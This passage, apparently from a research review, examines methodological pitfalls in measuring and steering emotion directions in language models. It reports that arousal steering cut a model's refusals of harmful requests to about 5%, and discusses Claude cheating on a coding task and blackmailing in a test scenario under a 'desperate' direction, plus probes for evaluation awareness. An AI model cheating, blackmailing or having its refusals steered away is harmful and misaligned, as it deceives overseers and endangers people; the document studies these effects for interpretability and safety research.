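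Keeman's checks on the larger set suggest that the wording of the vignettes could explain some of the readings. A sentiment lexicon, which scores a text mainly by adding up ratings of individual words, gave the vignettes significantly more negative scores than the controls. The test statistics imply that it would rank a random vignette as more negative than a random control about 69% of the time. A neural classifier that uses context did only slightly better, at 73%. The words behind the lexicon's scores included "wrong", "death" and "died", none of which named an emotion. Keeman points out that the lexicon's fixed ratings could not have identified the emotions, since they scored rage as slightly positive and amazement as negative. But a classifier trained on the vignettes can learn that "died" goes with grief. Keeman does not report training one on word counts alone, which would be the most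 direct check.

The neural classifier identified the right emotion for only 5.2% of the vignettes, compared with 82.5% of the texts with emotion words. The low score does not mean that the vignettes lack the information, because the classifier was trained on Reddit comments, has seven labels for Keeman's eight emotions, and labelled much of the set "disgust".

A classifier could also rely on topic. Four vignettes share each combination of emotion and situation, so it can learn to recognise bereavement and label it grief. In every model, Keeman tested whether each emotion in one situation resembles the same emotion in another more than it resembles other emotions. None of the 48 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests, but with so few vignettes the tests could easily have missed a real effect. The last column of the table is better evidence, because there the classifier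 learned from other people's descriptions and still did well on Keeman's vignettes, although words like "died" could have helped there too.

Testing the readings on two kinds of text would distinguish the explanations. One kind uses words associated with grief but expresses none, such as an inventory for a shop that sells urns. The other describes a dangerous situation without using words for fear, as the Tylenol prompts do. The *AIPsy-Affect* pairs would also be useful for testing emotion directions. Keeman's results come from classifiers trained to find whatever distinguishes the texts, so they do not show whether a difference of means computed from stories picks up the same information.

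### Emotion structure in single words

Hollowell did the word-counting calculation on Gemma 2 27B with the same stories as the full replication. The calculation ran none of the model's layers, so word order and context did not affect the result. For example, "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would contribute the same numbers.

| Measure | Static embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
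| Correlation of first axis with human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of second axis with human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine similarity of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |
| Cosine similarity of "compassionate" and "empathetic" | 0.954 | 0.965 |

Much of the map of emotions can therefore be recovered from the words in the stories. With static embeddings, the first axis explains about 23% of the variance in people's valence ratings, compared with 52% at layer 31. Static embeddings also produce a pattern of similarities among the 171 directions that is close to the one at layer 31, with a score of 0.88 where 1 would be identical. Finding that fear lies near panic and opposite joy is thus not evidence that the model has worked out how anyone in a story feels.

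However, the baseline does not show that the directions at layer 31 respond only to words. Two sets of directions can be arranged the same way relative to each other and still give different readings for a sentence such as "she was no longer afraid". One could measure how much context adds by comparing the two sets' readings on the same passages, particularly passages whose emotional words don't match the situation.

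Hollowell concludes that the network has to build its own representation of arousal, but bases this only on the second axis, whose correlation with arousal rises from 0.18 to 0.67. Before layer 27, arousal lines up better with the first or third axis than with the second. At layer 26, the second axis alone has a correlation of 0.41, while the second and third together reach 0.71. The embeddings may also contain information about arousal that the second axis does not capture.

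Evidence from several languages limits how far exact wording can explain the readings. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, from stories in English, Mandarin Chinese, Russian, Spanish and German. For each pair, a language model wrote two stories from a shared setup, changing only the concept. Directions extracted without one of the languages still ranked stories in that language correctly more than 99% of the time in the median case. Matching particular strings of letters could not produce this result, but matching the meanings of single words could, since multilingual models often represent "trembling" and its translations similarly. Most of the concepts were also not emotions. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the extraction method mainly captures habits of English prose.

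### What highlighted tokens show

Papers on emotion directions often show passages with darker shading on tokens that have higher readings. Readers naturally take the darkest token to be where the model detected the emotion. Hollowell tested this by running Gemma over 47,274 documents, about 25 million tokens, and recording where each direction's reading was highest.

For 90 of the 171 directions, or 52.6%, the highest reading fell on a token with no conceptual content:

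- 21.1% peaked on numerals.
- 13.5% peaked on punctuation or symbols.
- 11.7% peaked on blank space.
- 6.4% peaked on function words, such as "the" or "of".

This is a minimum, because Hollowell did not try to judge the remaining peaks. For example, the word "pounding" on its own could describe a heart or a hammer.

Hollowell put 200 random directions through the same procedure, and 66.0% of their peaks were of this kind, compared with 51.5% for emotion directions. Part of the problem therefore comes from looking at extreme readings, whatever the direction. Emotion directions also peak on meaningful words more often than random directions do, though the advantage is modest.

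The numerals come from a collection of chat logs that replaces people's names with codes such as "NAME_1". The peak often falls on the digit, as in a sentence saying that NAME_1 was overjoyed. Eight of the ten directions in Hollowell's joy group peak on the same digit. Directions for fear also share their peaks. The top 20 passages for each of 16 fear-related directions give only 72 distinct peaks out of a possible 320. Many of these peaks are on bodily signs of fear, and Hollowell compares the group to a single detector of racing hearts. A figure that shows "frightened" activating on a passage is therefore weak evidence for "frightened" over "scared", because the two directions share 19 of their top 20 passages.

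The highest reading in a document rarely falls on the emotion's own name. Across the top 20 documents for every emotion, 148 contain the name, and it has the highest reading in only nine of them (6.1%). This is evidence against the directions being detectors for their own labels, but it does not show that they ignore those labels. The top documents average about 1,150 tokens, so if the name appears once or twice in such a document, a randomly chosen token would be the name less than 0.2% of the time. The name is therefore far more likely than an average token to have the highest reading.

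A peak on punctuation may also be a valid reading. Attention heads copy information forward, so the full stop after a sad sentence can hold more information about the sentence than any word in it. Hollowell cites earlier work by Tigges and colleagues, who found that models summarise sentiment at punctuation and names, and proposes removing the emotion directions' components only at such tokens. If readings elsewhere and the model's output then change, the model uses the information stored there.

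Whole passages are more informative than single tokens. Hollowell reports that the readings rise across emotional stretches of text and stay low around them, even where the token with the highest reading is a comma. Readings from directions with similar geometry also rise and fall together on natural text, with a correlation of 0.907. Since similar directions give similar readings on nearly any text, this mostly confirms the geometry and is little evidence that the readings follow emotion.

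While choosing passages for a figure, Hollowell found that most of the highest readings for "desperate" and "surprised" came from text without relevant emotional content. They fell on contractions such as "don't" and "couldn't" and on references to citations or figures, and a patent for a combustion engine ranked high for both emotions. An assistant whose code keeps failing will write "doesn't work" and "can't pass" more and more often. If Claude's "desperate" direction also responds to negation, that could explain some of the rise in readings during repeated failure. Nobody has shown that it does, and Claude's directions come from a different model and a different set of stories from Hollowell's. Researchers could check by taking readings on calm text with as many negations, such as a list of features that a program doesn't support.

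### Steering through words

Gemma's emotion directions, like Claude's, favour emotional words in the output. When Hollowell fed them straight into the output step, "nervous" favoured "anxiety" and "nervousness", and "desperate" favoured "desperation" and "afford". *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports the same tendency for directions averaged over three models that process images as well as text.

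This direct effect on words can predict how well steering works. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the effect of steering on 24 families of concepts correlated at 0.73 to 0.84 with how strongly each direction favoured the target words in the output step. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) builds directions from lists of associated words. In a preliminary experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, one of these directions raised a refusal score from 0.46 to 1.66, compared with 1.36 for a standard steering method. The fact that a direction changes behaviour is therefore no evidence that it represents more than vocabulary.

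Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* to explain why emotional steering affects refusals. They computed directions for 27 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing online comments labelled with each emotion to neutral comments. They then asked the model to rate each emotion's valence and arousal, and fitted two directions at right angles along which the emotions' positions best matched the ratings. The plane containing these directions is the valence-arousal subspace.

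The valence direction is a better measure than the arousal direction. On 44,728 words that people had rated, readings correlated with the human ratings at up to 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. The arousal direction was also weak in steering, because adding it made the model's writing more intense by 0.50 points on a five-point scale, while adding the valence direction did so by almost as much (0.49).

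Even so, the arousal direction had a large effect on refusals. At a strength of 0.45, adding it cut refusals of harmful requests from 87% to about 5%, while random directions changed them by at most three percentage points. Subtracting the arousal direction raised refusals on another set of requests from 20% to 86%. Refusals in two Qwen models changed in the same way, but only with much stronger steering.

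Sun and colleagues call their explanation lexical mediation. Llama's refusals nearly all start alike, with 77.1% containing "I can't" and 83.4% opening with "I", compared with 4.6% of its compliant answers. Compliant answers often start with "Here" or "Yes". The output step gives each token a score, the dot product of the final activity with a list of numbers for that token. If u is this list, adding s·d to the final activity changes the gap between the scores of "I" and "Here" by

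s × d·(u for "I" − u for "Here")

apart from a rescaling that the model applies first. If refusal words lie towards one side of the valence-arousal plane and compliance words towards the other, moving across the plane makes one kind of opening likelier. The model then continues the answer it has begun.

The first-token probabilities changed as this account predicts. The log-odds in the table compare refusal words with compliance words, and a change of −2.18 cuts the odds of a refusal word to about one ninth.

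| Arousal steering | Change in log-odds of refusal words | Prompts where a refusal word is the likeliest start | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | +5.20 | 97% | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | +1.89 | 94% | 90.0% |
| None | 0 | 91% | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | −2.18 | 88% | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | −5.63 | 68% | 59.5% |

These numbers do not establish whether words like "I can't" produce the refusal or merely express it. If something else leads a model to refuse, the model will also become more likely to start with those words.

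Sun and colleagues froze the scores of 21 refusal and compliance tokens at their unsteered values. Under mild steering towards low arousal, freezing these tokens reduced refusals from 90.0% to 44.0%, while freezing 21 random tokens had no effect. They conclude that the word probabilities are part of what makes up refusal.

The comparison without steering undermines that conclusion. Freezing the scores at their unsteered values should change nothing in an unsteered model, yet refusals dropped from 86.5% to 26.0%. The drop, which Sun and colleagues do not explain, suggests that the procedure disrupted the model in some other way. Steering also raised refusals while the scores were frozen, from 26.0% to 44.0%. Without freezing, it raised them from 86.5% to 90.0%, where there was little room for an increase. At least some of the effect must therefore come from something other than the scores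 of those 21 tokens.

Three other results fit poorly with the account:

- **Valence and arousal.** The average refusal word and the average compliance word differ by 0.023 in valence but only about 0.007 in arousal. Valence should then control refusals better, but arousal does. Sun and colleagues give the angle between the groups as 256°, which would mean mostly arousal, but their own averages imply about 197°, which is mostly valence.
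- **Joy.** The model rates joy as very pleasant and highly arousing, so adding the "joy" direction should reduce refusals. It raised them from 86.5% to 95.5%. The directions for anger, disgust, excitement, fear and sadness raised them too, so the six may share an effect that depends on neither valence nor arousal.
- **The refusal direction.** A direction computed from refused and accepted requests lies almost at right angles to the plane, at 86.5°, yet steering with it cut refusals to 2.0%. The most effective way of controlling refusals hardly involves valence or arousal.

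Evidence from ordinary prompts also suggests that a shift in the first token is an unreliable guide to the whole answer. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, added statements of distress to requests without changing what the user wanted. For harmless requests, the first token shifted towards refusal in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The share of unhelpful answers rose from 5.7% to 22.9% in Qwen but only from 18.2% to 21.4% in Llama. Some answers failed without any refusal words, as when the model comforted the user and ignored the question.

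A direction's effect on word choice could therefore plausibly explain part of its effect on refusals, but it may not explain cheating and blackmail. Refusals have a standard opening that a small shift in word probabilities can trigger, whereas a dishonest function starts much like an honest one. Emotional words cannot explain the effect of adding the "desperate" direction in the summing task, because Claude's wording stayed composed. They might explain its effect in the blackmail scenario, because the direction makes words such as "urgent" more likely and Claude wrote frantic reasoning before it threatened anyone. Even then, an emotion representation could have caused the frantic words, which in turn led to the threat.

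Researchers could test whether steering acts through the words the model writes by giving the steered model's frantic reasoning to an unsteered model to continue. If the unsteered model blackmails about as often as the steered one, the words are enough to produce the effect. Researchers could also keep the steering on and replace the reasoning with a calm version containing the same facts. If blackmail stays common, the direction must be acting through something other than the words the model has written.

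## Do prompt length, token position and extraction choices change the readings?

Adding a frightened sentence to a prompt also makes the prompt longer, and an agent whose attempts keep failing has a longer transcript than one that succeeds on its first try. Length could therefore confound any link between readings and behaviour. Readings also depend on which token and layer researchers take them from, what they subtract, and what text they use to build the direction.

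### Emotional sentences also add length

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tested whether putting an emotional sentence before a question changes how accurately a model answers it. They had GPT-4o write sentences of five to eight words that express happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" They added these to questions from six benchmarks, on subjects including school mathematics, medicine and social situations. Accuracy usually changed very little, though the effects were larger and less consistent on the social questions.

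Zhao and colleagues compared prompts containing an emotional sentence with prompts that left it out. They included no neutral sentences of equal length, so we cannot tell whether a change comes from the emotion or from having any extra sentence. This ambiguity is visible in their results on mathematical word problems, where they also tried putting the sentence after the question and paraphrasing the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the range across the six emotions.

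| Model | No added sentence | Sentence before | Sentence after | Question paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.0 | 94.6–95.4 | 94.1–94.5 | 88.4–93.5 |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7 | 92.9–94.9 | 93.5–94.1 | 87.0–92.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0 | 94.6–95.1 | 94.6–95.3 | 87.2–93.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.9 | 93.7–94.2 | 93.3–94.3 | 86.7–92.7 |

In DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS, adding an emotional sentence after the question lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points for all six emotions. Since happy sentences did this as well as angry ones, an unemotional sentence might have the same effect. Paraphrasing the question lowered accuracy more. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the new wording, which is plausible, but they had no unemotional paraphrases for comparison. Surprised paraphrases lowered accuracy by 6.6 to 7.8 points and happy ones by only 1.3 to 2.7, so either surprise is unusually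 harmful or the surprised paraphrases changed the problems more.

Their test of intensity is a fairer comparison, because "I am very happy" and "I am extremely happy" have the same number of words. Accuracy on medical questions stayed close to the baseline with either. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) also reports small effects from adding emotional text to the original prompts, ranging from a 0.1% fall in accuracy to a 2.2% rise.

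Neither study measured the models' internal activity. If someone took readings on the same prompts, adding the frightened sentence would probably raise the "afraid" reading, but it would also always lengthen the prompt. Any change in accuracy could then be linked to either the higher reading or the longer prompt.

### Readings in long transcripts

Nobody appears to have published a study that directly measures how emotion readings change with length alone. This matters because researchers build the directions from stories about a paragraph long, then use them on much longer text. The programming session in which Claude wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens is more than a thousand times as long as one of those stories. If a model's activity drifts as a text gets longer, its emotion readings may drift too.

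The cleaning step may remove some of this drift. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) suggests that the components this step removes mostly encode word frequency, length and formatting, but does not measure what they contain. The step can remove an effect of length only if the neutral dialogues vary in length.

Existing evidence makes it unlikely that readings depend on length alone. In the transcript of the wrong proof that Peiris discusses, the "desperate" reading rose, fell and briefly rose again as the transcript grew. *The Assistant Axis* also reports no uniform trend for directions that describe a model's persona. In long conversations about philosophy or therapy, readings often moved away from the usual assistant persona, but they generally stayed stable in coding conversations. In some writing conversations, they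 started further from the assistant persona and moved back towards it. Topic therefore matters more than the number of turns, at least for persona. Length could still have a gradual effect that is hidden by these larger changes.

Length can also affect the result when researchers combine readings from many tokens into one number. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several ways of doing this, including the average, the highest value, the last token and the highest average over any short run of tokens. The highest value tends to increase with length by chance. If readings at different tokens were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9. Readings at neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real increase is smaller, but the highest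 value will still exceed a fixed alarm threshold more often in long transcripts.

Averaging avoids that problem but doesn't necessarily remove the effect of length. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) gives an example unrelated to emotion, using two Qwen models that process numbers one digit at a time. When the researchers added up the scores for a number's digits, the correlation they were studying was −0.098 in one model and −0.162 in the other, but when they averaged the scores, it was +0.097 and +0.233. The positive correlations came from differences between shorter and longer numbers, and disappeared when the researchers standardised the scores within each length.

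### Correcting for length

A common statistical correction is the partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two quantities correlate after removing what a third quantity predicts about each. With R for the reading, B for the behaviour and L for length, the formula is

partial correlation = (r_RB − r_LB × r_LR) / √((1 − r_LB²)(1 − r_LR²))

Suppose that across many transcripts the "desperate" reading correlates at 0.50 with cheating, length correlates at 0.60 with cheating, and length correlates at 0.70 with the reading. These numbers are invented. The correction gives

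(0.50 − 0.60 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.36)(1 − 0.49)) = 0.08 / 0.57 = 0.14

The reading accounts for 25% of the variance in cheating before the correction for length, but afterwards it accounts for only 2% of the variance that length doesn't explain.

Correcting for length can change which methods appear to work. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tests whether the numerical representation of a sentence contains information about how many propositions the sentence expresses. Token count alone had a correlation of 0.81 with the number of propositions, higher than two of the three trained classifiers. After correction for length, token count had no detectable correlation left, while the classifiers kept correlations of 0.40 to 0.49. On pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens, an established tool for counting propositions scored 41.6%, which is worse than guessing.

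The same correction can be misleading if length helps cause the behaviour being studied. Suppose an agent has a fixed token budget. As its transcript grows, the remaining budget shrinks, and running low activates a representation of desperation that makes cheating more likely. Removing whatever length predicts would then also remove much of the desperation.

The invented correlations fit this story exactly. Let length correlate at 0.917 with the representation of desperation, and let that representation correlate at 0.655 with cheating. The reading measures the representation imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.764. If length affects cheating only through desperation, the observed correlations are products of these three:

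- length and cheating: 0.917 × 0.655 = 0.60
- length and reading: 0.917 × 0.764 = 0.70
- reading and cheating: 0.655 × 0.764 = 0.50

Here length affects cheating only through desperation, yet the partial correlation between the reading and cheating, controlling for length, is only 0.14. Length tracks the representation more closely than the reading does, so controlling for length leaves mostly measurement error in the reading. Even if the reading were perfect, its correlation with cheating would fall from 0.65 to 0.33.

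An explanation that doesn't involve desperation fits the correlations almost as well. Models may follow their instructions less carefully in long transcripts for some unrelated reason, while the reading simply rises with length. The reading and cheating would then correlate at 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, and a weak additional link would raise this to 0.50. The three correlations alone can't show which explanation is true.

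Using prompts of the same length in every condition avoids the dilemma, because length then needs no correction. The right comparison for an emotional sentence is a neutral one with the same number of tokens in the same place. For the agent, researchers could control the budget themselves by taking one transcript and changing only the line that reports the remaining budget, from 90,000 tokens to 10,000. If the "desperate" reading rises, length cannot be the reason.

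*Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* (2026) looks for signs of emotion in signals from the hardware running a model, and it matches the lengths of its prompts. Its 20 emotional prompts average 457 tokens and its 20 neutral ones 453. But the emotional prompts are crises told in the second person, while the neutral ones are dry passages about subjects such as geology and household appliances. Genre or the word "you" could therefore explain a difference between the two sets, though length cannot.

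Published test sets often don't control for prompt length. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that length alone distinguished harmful from harmless requests 79.9% of the time in one set, compared with 50% for guessing. In another set, length distinguished test questions from ordinary user requests 59.5% of the time. A direction that responded only to length would therefore appear somewhat able to detect harmful requests.

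### Which token to read

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared two token positions for telling from a Qwen3 model's activity whether an option in the prompt was short-term or long-term. Accuracy was about 93% at the last token before the reply, a line break that is identical in every prompt, and 99.2% at the last token of the option itself. The difference between the average activities for the two kinds of option was also over eleven times as large at the option's last token (30.30 versus 2.62). Anyone who steers by adding a fixed multiple of this difference, without first scaling it to a standard length, would therefore change the model's activity by over eleven times as much if they took the difference from that token.

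For emotions, by contrast, the last token before the reply can be the better choice, as it was for predicting the tone of Claude's replies. The two results are compatible, since readings at the end of an option help show what the option says, while readings at the start of a reply help show what the model is about to write. Researchers explaining cheating have to state whether they are measuring the content of an option or the model's upcoming reply.

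The best position can also vary from task to task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten ways of detecting from a model's activity whether it recognises that it is being tested. The best method scored highest just before the model began reasoning, with a median of 66.1% across four benchmarks (50% is chance), compared with 60.9% at the start of the reasoning. Further into the reasoning, scores fell to near chance on two benchmarks, but some methods reached about 70% towards the end on a set of hard reasoning problems. A researcher who tried every position and reported only the best would probably overstate how well the method works.

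### Subtracting the average activity

A model's activity has a large component that hardly changes from text to text. With m for the average activity over some set of texts, every reading splits into two parts:

(h · v) / ‖v‖ = (m · v) / ‖v‖ + ((h − m) · v) / ‖v‖

The part of a reading that comes from the average activity, m, is the same for every text, and centring removes it. Suppose the average activity is (10, 0) and two emotion directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). Typical text then has a reading of 6 on the first direction and −6 on the second. If a sad sentence changes the activity by (0, 1), both readings rise by only 0.8. The constant part cancels out when researchers compare two texts on one direction, but it remains when they look for the highest of 171 emotion readings on one text or compare two models.

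Hollowell shows how much difference this makes in Google's Gemma 2 family, which comes in three sizes, each in a base and an instruction-trained version. For each size, Hollowell used one set of 171 directions to take readings in both versions on the same 500 neutral dialogues, then averaged over the dialogues to get a profile of 171 numbers for each version. The table shows how closely the two versions' profiles correlate.

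| Size | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.997 | 0.833 |
| 9B | 0.999 | −0.121 |
| 27B | 0.999 | 0.954 |

Without centring, the two versions seem almost identical, and much of that agreement comes from their average activity. With centring, the agreement disappears in the 9B model. Hollowell traced the loss of agreement to a few of the 3,584 numbers that make up the activity at each token. Leaving out the most variable number raised the correlation from −0.121 to 0.77. Leaving out the top two raised it to 0.92, and the top 21 to 0.96. None of 200 random sets of 21 numbers had the same effect.

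The result at 9B does not show that training changed how the model responds to emotion. Centring makes the activity average to zero over the dialogues. The centred profile is nonzero only because Hollowell used cosine similarities, which divide each dialogue's activity vector by its magnitude. The profile therefore comes from a small remainder, about 2% as large as the quantity behind the original profile, and a few very variable numbers can easily dominate a remainder that small. Correlating the two versions' readings dialogue by dialogue would be a better test, because it would use the variation that centring is meant to expose.

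Researchers also differ in what they subtract when they build the directions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* removes the main components of neutral text but does not subtract the average over all emotions. Omitting that step doesn't change its map of emotions, because the standard method for finding the main axes subtracts the average anyway. The omission would change the readings, because every direction would still contain whatever the stories have in common.

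### Layers and stories

The same study separates the effect of the model from the effect of the stories. The researchers had two open models, the Swiss Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B, each write a set of stories, then used both sets to extract directions from each model. They correlated the two main axes with human ratings at every layer. The table gives the highest correlation in each case.

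| Model under study | Writer of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence hardly depends on which model wrote the stories, but arousal does. Gemma's stories work better for arousal in both models, so the advantage does not come from each model processing its own writing best. The researchers suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and mention more bodily signs of arousal, but they did not check. With only nine stories per emotion, a few vivid ones could make a difference.

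The first axis correlates with valence mainly in the later layers of Apertus but in the earlier layers of Gemma. In Apertus, the correlation is nearly zero until halfway through the 32 layers, then exceeds 0.60 by layer 21. In Gemma, it peaks at layer 13 or 16 of 42. With the stories written by Apertus, Gemma's correlation is close to zero by layer 18 and only recovers to about 0.2 at the end. The rule of reading two-thirds of the way through the layers would therefore suit Apertus but miss Gemma's peak by at least twelve layers. The overall arrangement of emotions changes much less between Gemma's layers, so the later ones may still represent valence along a direction other than the first axis.

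Readings can differ even between neighbouring layers. Hollowell read Gemma 2 2B two-thirds of the way through its 26 layers, rounding 17.33 to layer 17. At that layer, the second axis of the base version correlated with human arousal ratings at 0.499, compared with 0.668 in the 27B model, which could suggest that larger models represent arousal more clearly. At layer 18, however, the small model's correlation was 0.656, which nearly closed the gap. Hollowell had registered layer 18 as a check before collecting the data. Without it, the effect of rounding could have been mistaken for an effect of model size.

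Picking the layer with the best score still leaves the choice of layer unstable. For directions that detect whether a model is being tested, Noël found that the best layer often moved when the sample of test items changed, typically across about a quarter of the model's layers. The highest scores were so close that small changes decided which layer came first.

Changing the story topics has less effect than changing the writer has on arousal. Hollowell split the 100 story topics in half and built a separate set of directions from each half. Within a single model, after a rotation to align the sets, 88% to 92% of emotions in one set had the same emotion as their closest match in the other. But simple word counts matched about 88% of emotions across the same halves, so this stability could come largely from words that accompany an emotion whatever the topic.

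### Agreement between models and between implementations

In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compared twelve models from six families, with one to eight billion parameters. Each model was given short passages describing 20 emotions and a neutral state. Jeong measured the activity at each passage's last token, in the layer where the categories were most distinct, which was between 25% and 58% of the way through the model. Jeong then averaged the activity for each category and subtracted the average over all 21. To compare two models, Jeong calculated the similarity between every pair of categories within each model, giving 210 numbers per model, and correlated the two models' rankings of those pairs.

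The instruction-trained models from five of the families agreed closely, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.92. Gemma 3 1B was the exception. In its base version, activations for even unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.997, so nearly all activity pointed in the same direction and the small differences between emotions were unreliable.

Models with similar emotion maps can behave differently. The emotion maps of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B correlated at 0.81, but under repeated pressure from a user, Qwen abandoned a correct answer in eight of ten scenarios and Llama in two.

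Jeong also tried a different method, in which the model writes emotional text and researchers use its activity while it writes. Two implementations of this method produced almost unrelated maps in the same model, with correlations of 0.019 in Mistral 7B and 0.033 in Llama 3.1 8B. They differed in eight respects:

- five prompts or one
- ten samples per prompt or one
- always choosing the likeliest token or sampling at random
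- a limit of 256 or 100 tokens
- reading in the middle of the text or at its last token
- the middle layer or the most distinct one
- with or without the chat format
- subtracting the average of neutral stories or of all emotions

This result is striking because two papers could describe both implementations in the same words. But Jeong tested only two models and changed all eight choices at once, so the test cannot show which choices matter. The paper is also inconsistent about numerical precision. In one place it describes one implementation as running at lower precision than the other, but a figure caption states that both ran at the same precision, and the reported numbers only make sense if the caption is correct.

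Much of the disagreement between the two implementations may be noise. One used a single generated text per emotion. The other nominally used fifty, ten from each of five prompts, but its model always chose the most likely token and so generated the same text each time for a given prompt. The fifty samples therefore amount to about five different texts. Directions based on one text and on five would probably disagree even if every other choice were the same. Rerunning each implementation with new prompts would show how much of the disagreement comes from using so little text.

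Results from larger story sets support this explanation. When Hollowell repeatedly resampled the 1,200 stories for each emotion, 95% of the pairs of maps had a similarity of at least 0.9976. That measure is more lenient than Jeong's rank correlation, but the gap between the two results is still large.

The effect of numerical precision also depends on the method. Jeong compared models that store numbers in 16 bits with compressed 8-bit versions, keeping the other settings fixed. The maps correlated at only 0.215 in Mistral and 0.527 in Llama. The models wrote their own texts, so the 8-bit versions may have written different stories, which would also change the maps. Hollowell's models all read the same stories, and going from 16 to 32 bits left their activity almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.9999. That result may not hold for the much coarser 8-bit format, so a fair test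 would have the 8-bit and 16-bit versions read the same text.

### The wording behind a direction

Noël provides the best measurement of how much a direction depends on wording, though for directions meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Each direction is the difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs, called wrappers. The tasks inside the wrappers were identical, character for character.

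Two directions built from different tasks with the same wrapper (the prompt text that announces the test) had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different wrappers, the similarity averaged 0.37. The direction therefore depended far more on the wrapper than on the tasks.

The choice of wrapper could even reverse a conclusion about whether larger models score higher. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated 400 test questions and ordinary requests in four Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. The correlation between score and model size was +0.94 with one wrapper, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with a third. All three wrappers used the same announcement of a test and differed only in the text suggesting ordinary use. Across the 36 wrappers, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about the effect of model size, and both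 results fall within the range of these correlations.

Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. In a further analysis, Noël varied details that published descriptions usually leave out, such as which layers to include and whether to drop tokens containing only whitespace. These details accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other factor.

Noël then calculated how reliably a study could compare models if it used more wrappers or more test items. With k wrappers and n sets of items,

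reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + E/(kn))

where M is the variance between models, W measures how much the models' differences depend on the wrapper, I measures how much they depend on the items, and E is everything left over. A reliability of 1 would be perfect. With one wrapper and one set of items, it was 0.018. More items could never raise it above 0.021, because W was more than thirteen times as large as I. More wrappers could raise it to 0.541. To reach 0.80, a conventional standard, a study would need about nine wrappers, and only if the true differences between models were as large as published results imply. These estimates come from four models, and reliability with one wrapper ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three model families that Noël tested, so the exact numbers will not carry over to other cases.

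Nobody appears to have run this experiment on emotion directions. They may be less fragile, because the stories used to derive Claude's directions vary in topic and wording. But those stories all came from one prompt and one writing model, which may have given them shared features, as a wrapper does. Hollowell's resampling cannot detect such features, because every sample contains them. Noël's directions were also extremely stable when only the tasks changed, but not when the wrapper changed too.

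### Which choices researchers can standardise

Some of these choices need only a convention. Others have no correct setting, and fixing them would make studies agree without making them right.

| Choice | What researchers can do |
|---|---|
| Length of added text | Match the number of tokens, counted with the model's own tokeniser, and their place in the prompt |
| Token position | Name the exact token before looking at the results, and say whether it should reflect the text or the coming reply |
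| Combining tokens | Use one rule for all texts, and check it on neutral texts of different lengths |
| Centring | Subtract the average over a named set of texts, and report readings with and without it |
| Precision and software | Fix them, and use the same stories when comparing settings |
| Layer | Report a range of layers around one chosen in advance |
| Story prompt and writing model | Use several, and report the result for each |

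The choice of software made almost no difference in Jeong's test on Llama 3.2 3B. The same directions, extracted with two common software tools, had an average cosine similarity of 0.999998.

The last row of the table requires the most computation, since a full set of 205,200 stories for each of nine prompts would come to more than 1.8 million. Smaller sets may be enough for some purposes. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* found a clear valence axis with 1,539 stories, and nine sets of that size would total fewer than 14,000. Its unstable results for arousal suggest that finer distinctions, such as between "desperate" and "afraid", would need larger sets.

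## Does steering show that an emotion representation causes behaviour?

Researchers who measure an emotion representation, however carefully, learn only that it accompanies a behaviour. The claim that desperation makes a model cheat therefore rests mainly on steering. It combines three claims, some of which could be true without the others.

The claim that a "desperate" representation causes cheating can mean three things. The first is that pushing the model's activity along the "desperate" direction can change how often it cheats. The second is that, when nobody intervenes, the model cheats partly because its activity has moved along that direction. The third is that the part of the direction that changes the behaviour is the part that represents desperation, rather than something else mixed in with it.

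Steering tests whether a direction can influence a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the model normally uses that direction to produce the behaviour. In Li and colleagues' maze experiments, pushing along their outcome direction changed some of the model's moves, but removing the direction hardly changed how the model responded to warnings. Steering also doesn't show whether the emotion a direction is named after causes the effect. The direction may also represent something else that causes it, just as a headache tablet that contains aspirin and caffeine may work because of either one.

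### Different directions with the same effect
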